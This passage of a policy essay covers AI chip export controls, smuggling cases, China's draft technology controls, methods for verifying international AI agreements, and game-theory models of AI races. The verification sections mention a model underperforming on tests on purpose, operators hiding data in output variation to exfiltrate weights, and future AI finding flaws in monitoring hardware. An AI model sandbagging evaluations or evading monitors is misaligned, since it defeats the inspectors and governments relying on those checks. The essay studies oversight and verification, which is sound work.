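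American law did not reach the Toshiba sale in this way, as Wrubel points out, because the goods were wholly foreign. The United States did restrict the resale of American parts and technology during the Cold War, but it was the only CoCom member to do so, and some Europeans called this technological imperialism. The newer rule goes further, and it weakens one temptation for allies to sell. A Taiwanese factory that turns down a Chinese order has less reason to fear that a South Korean one will take it, because both need American tools.

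Controls on chipmaking machines depend on allied governments. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. The Dutch government has withheld a licence to ship them to China since 2019, after American lobbying. In January 2023 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an unpublished understanding. Japan began controlling exports of 23 types of equipment that July, and the Netherlands began limiting exports of some older lithography machines in September.

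Japan and the Netherlands both had security reasons to agree, and each could expect the others not to take over its lost sales. But the United States could also extend its own rules to their machines, many of which use American parts or technology. When it widened those rules in December 2024, it exempted countries with comparable controls, including Japan and the Netherlands. Aligning with the United States therefore let them keep control over their own licences. The governments have not published enough to show which consideration mattered more.

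Grieco's worry about relative gains also applies among these allies. *Toshiba’s Big Technology Export Scandal* repeats a complaint from the lithography industry that the bans helped American makers of deposition and etching machines, which China could buy to partly make up for the missing lithography. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, expects Congress to pass a bill by the end of the year banning the sale of all ASML's immersion lithography machines to China. Congress would not need to legislate such a ban if the Dutch government saw enough advantage in it.

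| Supplier or host | Advantage of cooperating | Cost of selling anyway |
|---|---|---|
| European members of CoCom, 1950s | Defence against the Soviet Union, American aid | Loss of the aid |
| European members of CoCom, 1970s | Defence against the Soviet Union | Very little |
| Japan after 1987 | Access to the American market | Import bans on its firms |
| Netherlands and Japan since 2023 | Security, control of their own licences | American licensing of their machines |
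| South-East Asian countries with data centres since 2026 | A continuing supply of chips | Trade penalties, tighter licensing |

### Smuggling and the sale of H200 chips

The United States has not been consistent in its own controls. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, a powerful chip one generation behind its best, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 per cent of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its presumption of refusal with a case-by-case review. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that the most advanced chips remain banned. An ally that has given up Chinese sales for security may reasonably ask why the United States allows such sales in return for a share of the revenue.

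Nobody knows how many banned chips reach China. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, estimated that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Smuggling could therefore be either a minor or a major source of supply. Individual cases establish only a minimum. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, some relabelled with the name of an invented company.

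The largest case now under investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. In McGuire's account, which draws on the *New York Times*, the United States blocked sales to Chinese-headquartered companies worldwide in October 2023, and ownership of Megaspeed passed to a new Singapore entity three weeks later. Four days after that, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, then raised billions of dollars, with Alibaba as its main customer, and bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. The purchases needed no licence because the buyer was Singaporean on paper.

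Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. He said Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 after Nvidia's inspectors thought Megaspeed did not want them to look at some boxes (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). McGuire says Megaspeed still received chips from other Nvidia customers. One possible source was Aivres, the American affiliate of a blacklisted Chinese server maker. Aivres could buy chips without a licence because the rules did not cover Chinese firms inside the United States.

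In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that "no company alone can stop smuggling". He did not tell senators how many chips were diverted, which McGuire considers the most important missing fact. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear on 17 December.

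Some proposals would have chips report their location. A server in Singapore could send a random number to a chip that is supposed to be nearby, and the chip would sign it with a secret key and return it. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip in Shenzhen, 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer. A reply within 5 milliseconds would place the chip within 750 kilometres. The check fails if a smuggler extracts the key, and a chip that doesn't reply may just be offline. Huang said Nvidia already uses software called Fleet Intelligence to help locate its chips, and some senators want the Commerce Department to track the chips.

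### The November rule on overseas data centres

Chinese companies that could not import the best chips could still rent them in Malaysia or Singapore, and a location check does not show who is using a chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply chips to data centres that provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule took effect on 19 November and exempts recommendation systems for shops and social media.

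Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", added up across linked data centres. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that already exceed it must obtain a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, or face restrictions on future exports.

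The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies with American headquarters if the exporter files reports. The Commerce Department says it may impose import restrictions or tighter licensing on countries that tolerate evasion. The five countries never joined an agreement to withhold chips from China, so this is closer to coercion, in Goldsmith and Posner's sense, than to cooperation. Such pressure has limits, as the fate of a worldwide licensing plan from January 2025 shows. The Trump administration declined to enforce the plan amid protests from industry and allies, and the same rule formally repeals it.

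### China's draft controls

China is also becoming a supplier that can withhold technology from other countries. On 16 October 2026 it published a draft that would ban or restrict exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026) reports that the ban would cover models trained on sensitive national data and agents designed for uses such as defence. The commerce ministry said one aim was to keep AI under human control. It also called the revision routine and not directed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

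According to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, the draft would restrict any large model that was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), or ranks among the world's ten most capable. The limits would apply to selling or licensing the technology, transferring control of a company to foreigners, and installing unpublished models overseas. Customers abroad could still use Chinese models through apps and programming interfaces. Exporters must register in advance until the final list takes effect.

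The draft exempts technology that is already public, including the published versions of Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, although both exceed 2 trillion parameters. Restricting a file that anyone can download would be pointless. The draft is better suited to cases like Manus, a Chinese AI company that moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. In April 2026, China ordered the parties to undo the deal, and in August Manus announced that it was independent again.

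China can impose these limits without allies because it is restraining its own companies. The limits' effect still depends on other suppliers, since a foreign customer that cannot license a Chinese model may license an American one instead.

### Buying time or speeding up substitutes

Supporters think export controls provide time and leverage, while critics think they lead the target country to develop substitutes faster. Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War?* judges the Cold War controls successful, but says the isolation of the communist economies greatly helped the controls work. China trades with most of the world, and a ban on foreign chips guarantees its own chipmakers a large market. In 2025 Chinese officials even urged companies not to buy the weaker Nvidia chip that the United States was willing to let them have.

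Both sides could be right, because controls could reduce a country's chip supply at first and increase it later. Suppose a country gets 100 units of AI chips a year, 20 of them made at home, and its total supply would grow by 40 per cent a year without controls. Controls cut off the imports, but home production then grows by 80 per cent a year. The country has fewer chips than it would have had for about 6.4 years, and more after that. If smuggling adds 20 units a year at the start and grows as fast as home production, the shortfall lasts 3.6 years. If there is no smuggling and controls on chipmaking machines hold the growth of home production to 60 per cent a year, the shortfall lasts about 12 years.

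The numbers are invented, but they suggest that the Dutch and Japanese controls on machines may matter more than the American controls on chips. They also show why people who expect AI to change the balance of power within a few years value the delay more than those who expect a long contest.

The evidence on leverage is mixed. A control gives leverage only if the state that imposed it would lift it in exchange for something. As part of the 2025 truce over tariffs and rare earths, the United States suspended a rule, introduced only weeks earlier, that extended its controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted firms. It allowed H200 sales in return for money, not for any Chinese limit on AI. Controls may also make China less willing to accept such a limit while it is behind, because the limit would preserve the American lead. Yet Chan notes that the two countries were making progress on AI safety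 talks and a system for reporting dangerous incidents as China published its draft. So controls have not prevented modest cooperation, though reporting incidents restricts a state much less than capping its AI development would.

Better data could settle some of this. Nvidia and its customers could trace chips by serial number to particular data centres, which would replace the estimates of smuggling with a count. To measure substitution, researchers could compare the change in Chinese firms' share of their home market for the kinds of chipmaking machine that came under control with the change for kinds that never did. This would probably understate substitution, because governments tend to control the machines that China finds hardest to copy. To assess leverage, researchers could check the records of the AI talks to see whether Chinese negotiators offered more after the United States loosened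 its rules in December 2025 or after it tightened them in November 2026.

Dutch and Japanese licensing files would be the best evidence of whether these allies would enforce the controls without American pressure. If officials refused sales that Washington had never asked about, they probably support the controls themselves. But if they approved similar sales whenever Washington was not paying attention, the controls would weaken without that pressure.

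## Whether compliance with an AI agreement could be checked

Export controls are meant to keep a rival from getting chips. An agreement to limit AI would also have to cover the chips that each party already owns, and the other parties would want to check what those chips were doing. How well they could check depends on what the agreement limits, which might be the number of chips a state owns, the computation it uses to train a model, the model's abilities, or how the state uses the model, such as for military decisions.

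Chips are the easiest thing to check because they are physical objects that come from very few factories. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and that only three firms make the fast memory that goes with them. Training is harder to detect. It keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, drawing power and giving off heat, but it can be hard to distinguish from running a finished model, which uses much the same arithmetic.

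A model's abilities leave no trace outside the model, so inspectors have to test for them, and the developer may make the model underperform, or the model may do so on purpose. How a model is used is the hardest thing to check, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, and a small model may be enough for a narrow military task. To rule out a forbidden use, inspectors would have to know about every working copy of the model.

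Proposals for AI agreements therefore tend to limit computation, as a rough stand-in for danger. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which set numerical limits. These four would ban training runs at thresholds ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training might use 40 per cent of that. At this rate, 1,000 H100s would take 29 days to reach the lowest limit, and 100,000 would take nine and a half months to reach the highest.

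### A cheat with billions to spend

Two surveys of verification methods assume that the violator is a government. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes a government willing to spend billions of dollars on a secret AI project and perhaps billions more on defeating the checks. Having to pay 20 per cent more for training in order to disguise it would not deter such a government, so the survey suggests aiming for checks that make a forbidden training run take at least 100 times as long.

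Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, assume that chip designers, manufacturers and cloud companies may all be helping the government to cheat. They consider only activities that use thousands of chips for months. Inspectors would have to establish whether the declared work happened as described, whether it obeyed the rules, whether the declared sites did anything else, and whether there are undeclared sites. A government that cheats will do so where the checks are weakest. If inspectors had a 95 per cent chance of catching a violation of each of the first three kinds but only a 20 per cent chance of finding an undeclared site, the government would build a hidden site.

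Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could help with all four questions. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the cables between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. States could start using the human layers fairly soon, but the technical ones still need a lot of research.

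### Inside a declared data centre

If a state declared a data centre with 10,000 H100s, inspectors would start by checking a random sample of chips against a register, using identifiers that are hard to forge. Cameras and guarded exits would show whether chips left between visits, and the site's power use would give a rough check on the total. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable" but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't be continuous. Inspectors could also visit during construction to look for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants.

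Next, the inspectors would check the training itself. The operator would keep the code, the data and copies of the model saved at regular intervals. The inspectors would choose a few stretches of training at random and rerun each from one saved copy to the next. If the result was close enough to the next copy, that stretch probably happened as declared. Rerunning only a few stretches would take much less computing power than the original run. But an operator might be able to fabricate a convincing record of training that never took place, so researchers are looking for further tests to catch this.

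Rerunning the declared work does not show that the chips did nothing else, so inspectors would also have to account for the chips' time. Over 90 days, 10,000 chips provide 900,000 chip-days. A run of 10²⁴ operations, the lowest proposed limit, uses about 29,000 of them, so enforcing that limit would mean accounting for about 97 per cent of the chips' time. This is difficult because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. A run declared as 10²⁵ operations may really have taken 1.5 × 10²⁵ because of this, and an operator could pass off forbidden work as repetition. The highest limit would be much easier to enforce at this site, which could do only about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days even if it did nothing but train.

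Power sensors could help distinguish training from running a finished model, but a state could afford to disguise the difference. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting inspectors read the code once while recording the chips' power use and other activity. The inspectors would then watch for departures from the recorded pattern and ask to see the code again only if they found one.

Another option is to limit the cables that connect chips. Chips training a large model together constantly exchange large updates, while chips that answer questions in text need to send very little. Inspectors could require chips to be arranged in groups of, say, 128, with fast links within each group and slow links between groups. Scher and Thiergart think this could be ready in less than a year and would not require access to code. The limit would make image and video generation harder, and it would stop working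 if developers learned to train large models with much less communication.

### Checking the work without seeing it

The secrets that the inspected state most wants to protect are its code and its model's weights, the numbers that training produces. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a gateway that would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The gateway would compute a hash of the data passing through, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes but does not reveal the data. Inspectors would receive only the hashes.

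Later the inspectors would choose some hashes at random, and the operator would have to send the original data to a secure facility, which would rerun the work and report whether it matched. Checking 3,200 records would give inspectors a 96 per cent chance of catching an operator who had misreported one record in a thousand, however many records there were. Neither side would have to trust the other's processors, because simple optical splitters would give each side its own copy of what the other's devices sent.

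Nobody has built the gateway yet, but Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Its biggest weakness is that a model's answers can vary slightly between identical runs, and an operator could hide information in the variation. In their worst case, the operator of a very large data centre could smuggle out a one-terabyte model this way in under three days. Making the answers exactly repeatable would remove most of this weakness, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published software for that purpose in April 2026. The gateway also can't detect work that stays inside the building, and it is useless if the building has another way to communicate.

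Both sides must also be able to trust the secure facility. In Baker and colleagues' version, the inspecting side supplies and runs the computers, while the inspected side controls the doors and cables so that little more than a yes-or-no answer gets out. Scher and Thiergart warn that agreeing on the equipment could take years, because any of the many suppliers might have planted a flaw.

Some chips already support confidential computing, which is meant to let two parties run an agreed program on data that neither can see in full. The UK AI Security Institute used it in a pilot with the developer Anthropic to test AI models. But Baker and colleagues report that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and a government could put far more effort into an attack.

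The table gives Scher and Thiergart's estimates of how long it would take to design and install some of these methods.

| Method | Time needed | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | Under 1 year | Inspectors need access |
| Whistleblower programmes | Under 1 year | State surveillance of staff |
| Limiting the links between groups of chips | Under 1 year | Hinders some permitted uses |
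| Switching chips off and checking their power supply | Under 1 year | Gives up the chips' benefits |
| Comparing power use with a recorded pattern | Under 2 years | Inspectors must sometimes see code |
| Proving that a tested model is the one in use | 1–4 years | Chips may not be secure enough |
| Rerunning parts of the training | 1–5 years | Needs a facility both sides trust |
| Secure processors that monitor or block chips | 2–5 years | Needs new hardware |

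Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of these figures. They also assume that governments are as determined as the United States was after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and no government has yet been that determined about AI verification. The time still needed has not necessarily fallen by two years since they made the estimates in November 2024. Baker and colleagues found only a few million dollars of funding for the relevant hardware in 2024 and 2025, and in July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten still described important parts as unfinished.

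### Finding the sites nobody declared

Investigators checking compliance could start with sales records. Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for 100 hidden sites with 10,000 chips each. The 140,000 chips that smugglers may have taken to China in 2024 would fill 14 sites of that size.

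Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI has located only 15 per cent of the chips, although it searched only for large data centres.

Satellites can help find large data centres. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers. It could fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and few American commercial buildings of that size have a cooling tower, so it would look odd from above. A data centre with 1,000 chips could use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 chips would fit in a 12-metre container.

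One program for classifying satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records are also less useful for finding small data centres. The world probably has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough for governments to investigate each one, but it has 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

The next table shows how long a hidden site would need to reach three of the proposed limits, under the same H100 assumptions as before.

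| Chips at the hidden site | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations | Would satellites notice an undisguised site? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years | Probably not |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years | Probably |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months | Almost certainly |

Satellites could therefore help considerably in enforcing a limit of 10²⁷, but not one of 10²⁴. A state could also disguise its site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, though they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. Their figure for what satellites can detect is based on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

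Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres, partly because developers are learning to train one model across several distant sites. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, the hidden stock could not grow, and they would mainly have to search for chips made before tracking began. The stock of untracked chips is growing quickly, so starting early may be more useful than having better satellites.

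People who work on an AI project may report violations that satellites miss. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 credits 287 contributors. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 94 per cent chance that at least one would do so. With 30 people, the chance would be 26 per cent. The real chances may be lower, because a government could choose loyal staff and watch them closely. Fewer people would also know of a violation if AI systems did more of the research. Biopreparat, the Soviet germ-weapons organisation, employed thousands of people, yet the Biological Weapons Convention had been in force for 14 years before Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its scientists, defected.

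### Chips that can refuse to work

A hidden site would matter less if hardware attached to its chips enforced the agreement wherever they were. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), written for a British government research agency, explores this approach, known as FlexHEGs. A small secure processor would sit beside each AI chip, inside an enclosure that disabled the chip if anyone tampered with it.

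The secure processor could record what the chip had done and sign the record, so that inspectors could compare it with the operator's declaration. It could also block work, for example by stopping the chip after a fixed number of operations until a new licence arrived, or by preventing the chip from exchanging data with too many others. The parties could change the rules later without replacing the hardware.

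The power to block work also gives states a reason to refuse the device, because whoever controls the licences could shut down another country's AI industry. One safeguard would be to require several parties to approve any change to the rules. Baker and colleagues suggest a weaker version in which the inspected state issues its own licences and the inspectors can only view them, so they could see a violation but not stop it.

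Both sides would have to trust the processor's design, the enclosure and the factories. They might design the processor together and make each other justify every choice. If they could not agree, each side could supply its own processor, and the chip would run only when the two gave the same output. The enclosure is harder to verify, because engineers have less experience proving that a physical barrier is secure than checking software.

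Aarne and Petrie also suggest testing one finished device in every thousand, and taking detailed images of the chips in some of them. If a cheat had slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, the testers would have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one. With 5,000 the chance would be over 99 per cent, so sampling works well against a state that needs thousands of chips for a forbidden training run. It would do almost nothing against a state that needed only one compromised device, which might be enough to copy a powerful model out of the system. Even close testing may miss a flaw, and Cankaya and colleagues cite an April 2026 survey that found no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture is enough against a highly capable adversary.

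Scher and Thiergart estimate that adding secure processors to existing chips would take one to three years, and that new chips with the protection built in would take two to five years to become a large share of the world's stock. Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. At that price, replacing all 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count would cost about $600 billion. Adding processors to old chips should be cheaper, but inspectors would have to find those chips first, so FlexHEGs would not remove the need to search for hidden sites.

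### Better algorithms, small experiments and secrets

Limits on computation become less effective as algorithms improve, which is the most serious objection to them. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train would take about 10²⁴ two years later, and a hidden site with 10,000 H100s could train it in three days instead of 29.

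The parties could keep lowering the limit, and inspectors could still monitor each declared chip. But inspectors would also have to find ever smaller hidden sites. Baker and colleagues accept that no such limit can hold for ever. They think verification should cover the most advanced systems, so that governments have time to prepare defences before the same abilities spread. States would therefore be agreeing to a delay, and might also need to slow chip production to extend it.

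A state could also obey every limit while its researchers looked for better algorithms in small experiments. Baker and colleagues do not cover small-scale work, partly because checking it would mean intruding on ordinary computer users. At least one proposal would monitor groups of as few as 16 H100s, which many universities and small companies could afford at about $480,000 by the price above. Inspectors could interview leading researchers and keep track of where they worked, but a good idea can fit in a short file. No method in either survey could reliably detect this kind of research. An agreement could still stop a state from using its discoveries in a large declared data centre, but those discoveries would let the state move faster if it later withdrew.

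The methods might also fail against much more capable AI. Scher and Thiergart warn that future systems could find flaws in hardware that takes years to replace, or even ways to make advanced chips outside the monitored factories. AI could also help inspectors, for example by reading secret code and reporting only whether it broke a rule. But both sides would first have to trust the AI inspector, which may be no easier than trusting a human one.

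Inspection may also expose secrets, which is partly why Vaynman and Volpe expected military AI to fall in their "dead zone" for arms control. This would be much less of a problem at declared data centres if the gateway and the secure facility worked as intended, because inspectors would receive little beyond hashes and a verdict. But searching for hidden sites could take inspectors into military bases and ordinary factories, where they might learn secrets unrelated to AI. Scher and Thiergart recommend building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, which would help only with the data centres a state was willing to declare.

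Governments could test much of this before they negotiate a treaty. One could hide chips on its own territory and ask an ally to find them, then repeat the exercise with fewer chips until the ally failed. A company could let outside inspectors monitor a data centre while a separate team tried to run an undeclared training job there. Baker and colleagues recommend similar pilot programmes and simulated attacks, which would replace some of the guesses in the surveys with measured detection rates.

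## Whether keeping an AI agreement would serve each state's interest

Inspectors can make an AI agreement worth keeping without catching every violation, but they must catch enough of them, early enough, that a government expects to lose by cheating. Gan calculates how much detection this requires for two countries, one six months behind the other, that agree to stop improving frontier AI for 36 months while continuing safety research.

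The payoffs in Gan's prisoner's dilemma rest on assumptions about what the two countries value. Each country values survival at 1 and strategic control at 4, and they share control equally unless one breaks out and takes all of it. Advancing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. The chance of an AI catastrophe, which would destroy everything of value, is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Joint restraint therefore gives each country 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5, while a successful breakout gives the country that advances 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2.

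Suppose inspectors have a chance *q* of exposing a secret advance within the response window. If they expose it, the other country resumes development and both get the race payoff of 1.0. If they don't, the cheat gets 3.2. Cheating is no better than restraint if

3.2(1 − *q*) + 1.0*q* ≤ 2.5

which requires *q* to be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent. A country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. This level of monitoring deters only a government that has these payoffs and judges the odds correctly. A government that was more ambitious, or less worried about catastrophe, might take the gamble and would probably win it.

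Closer monitoring would lower that risk, but at a cost to both countries. Gan measures monitoring by the average number of times a month it would expose a secret programme, and assumes that a rate of one a month would cost each country 27 on the payoff scale. Joint restraint is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither would pay for a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Deterrence at the start of the pause requires a rate of only 0.032, which costs 0.86, less than each country gains from the agreement. But even a rate of 0.056 gives only a 49 per cent chance of exposing a breakout within a year. A 90 per cent chance would cost each country 5.2, more than three times what the agreement is worth to it.

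### Why the time to respond shrinks

The follower is only six months behind, but it needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. At first it gets 81 per cent of its progress by learning from the leader's work, but it has less to learn as it closes the gap. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and Gan assumes their compute doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later therefore begins with the same capability but moves faster than one that starts earlier.

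| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring to deter it | Payoff from cooperating, after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Either country can get a payoff of 1.0 by refusing the agreement and racing. Cooperation is worth more than that until month 18.9, when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would last until month 31.8. After that, the leader is due to restart before the follower could overtake it. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would never sign the agreement.

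A slow response also shortens the agreement. If the leader needed two months to restart its programme after a violation was discovered, cooperation would end at month 10.9. Proposals for verification often omit the response. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, discuss detection but do not specify what response would deter a violation.

Gan's six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), where they are judgements in a worked example. The same group has proposed that the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040, about three times as long as Gan's example can support. The parties could lengthen the agreement by committing the follower to match the leader's safety research. If this cut the risk under joint restraint from 10 to 6.8 per cent, cooperation would last until month 25.5. They could also freeze their chip stocks,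 since in the model only growing compute shortens the catch-up time. In practice, secret improvements in algorithms could shorten it too.

Rivals with similar resources have less time to cooperate. A follower that was six months behind but had as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too fast for any agreement at Gan's baseline monitoring cost. If the two were also equal in capability, any secret advance would put the cheater ahead at once, so cooperation would depend on how large a lead is decisive. It could last until month 12.4 if a decisive lead takes the equivalent of 12 months of full-speed progress, but could not begin if six months is enough.

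### When the problem is trust

These results assume that each country would like to break an agreement if it could get away with it. Katzke and Futerman (2024) dispute this for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in almost every field. People who favour a race assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that the same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous, because it could lead to war between great powers or to humans losing control of the AI. In their view, states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does.

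A 2026 post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, gives a simple condition for this. Suppose that winning is worth *W*, catastrophe costs *D*, and nothing changes if nobody builds superintelligence. A country that builds it alone wins with probability 1 − *p* and causes a catastrophe with probability *p*. It does better to hold back, if its rival does, when

*p* > *W*/(*W* + *D*)

If catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the probability of catastrophe, *p*, has to exceed 50 per cent for keeping the agreement to be in a state's interest. If catastrophe is nine times as bad, *p* only has to exceed 10 per cent. One reader objected that a leader might value winning far more than these figures imply, for instance because they expect superintelligence to cure ageing.

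Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, compare the cost of haste with the advantage of being first. Let *A* be the payoff to the country that develops general AI first, *B* the payoff to the other, *c* the cost to both if either one rushes, and *x* the chance that a careful country still beats a hasty one. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

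(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

With *A* at 10, *B* at 2 and *x* at 0.3, rushing is worth 1.6 to a country whose rival is careful. If *c* is above 1.6, joint caution is stable, but so is a joint race, because a country whose rival is rushing bears the cost anyway and may as well try to win. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that adding existential risk to a model of the race can create conditions for cooperation.

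In Gan's own numbers, little separates a government that wants to cheat from one that would rather comply. If a government put the risk of catastrophe from a one-sided advance at 35 per cent instead of 20, it would expect 2.45 from a breakout, slightly less than the 2.5 it gets from mutual restraint, so it would not want to cheat. It would still need reassurance that its rival would hold back. At 40 per cent, the same risk as in a race between both countries, it would expect 2.2 from a breakout but only 0.4 from holding back while the rival advanced. It should then hold back only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will. Trust dilemmas therefore still call for inspectors, but their job is to reassure governments that would rather comply.

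Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom the post quotes, argued in 2024 that breakout is too easy for any such arrangement to last. He thought that governments that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that falling months behind could leave them behind permanently. This is a good reason to expect *W* to be high, but it is decisive only if *D* is not much higher.

### Four situations

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a race in which one state can be ahead. Each state chooses to race or to pause. Pausing is a slower, safer route to superintelligence, so one state still wins. A state that wins after racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of what it built, in which case everybody loses *C*. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is now the winner's advantage on a scale from 0 to 1. Uncertainty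 about the technology is σ, and a higher σ makes a lead less likely to decide the race.

A state will pause alongside a pausing rival if

*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15)(1 − e^(−0.15/σ))*L* − 1

where *L* is its chance of losing if both states make the same choice. It will pause even against a racing rival if

*C* ≥ (0.85*W*/0.15)(e^(0.15/σ) − 1)*L* − 1

With *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1, these thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9 for evenly matched states. The table applies them to several values of *C*.

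| Cost of losing control (a safe win is worth 1) | Evenly matched states | One state would win 88% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | The leader pauses and the other races |
| 5 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

The leading state risks little by pausing because it will probably win anyway. The trailing state expects to lose a safe contest, so it takes risks with safety unless it thinks that losing control would be very bad. If the winner's advantage falls to 0.7, or if σ doubles, the threshold for a joint pause between equally matched states drops from 1.6 to about 0.8.

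Cooperation becomes easier in this model as the gap between the states narrows. The trailing state joins a pause once *C* reaches 3.6 if it would win only 12 per cent of the time, but at 1.6 if the two are equal. In Gan's model, a closer rival is harder to deter because it can catch up sooner. Both results can hold, because a closer rival gains more from an agreement but also needs less time to catch up if it breaks the agreement. Gan also finds that a wider gap can make cooperation harder. If the leader would get 60 per cent of the control in a contested race instead of half, cooperation ends at month 2.9, because the follower has less to lose by cheating.

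### How far to believe the models

Both models depend on payoffs that nobody has measured. Roussel and colleagues base their 15 per cent on surveys in which between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers put the chance of a disaster of this size at 10 per cent or more. These surveys are a reason to take the risk seriously, but they do not establish any particular figure. Gan's date of month 18.9 depends on the assumed values of survival and control.

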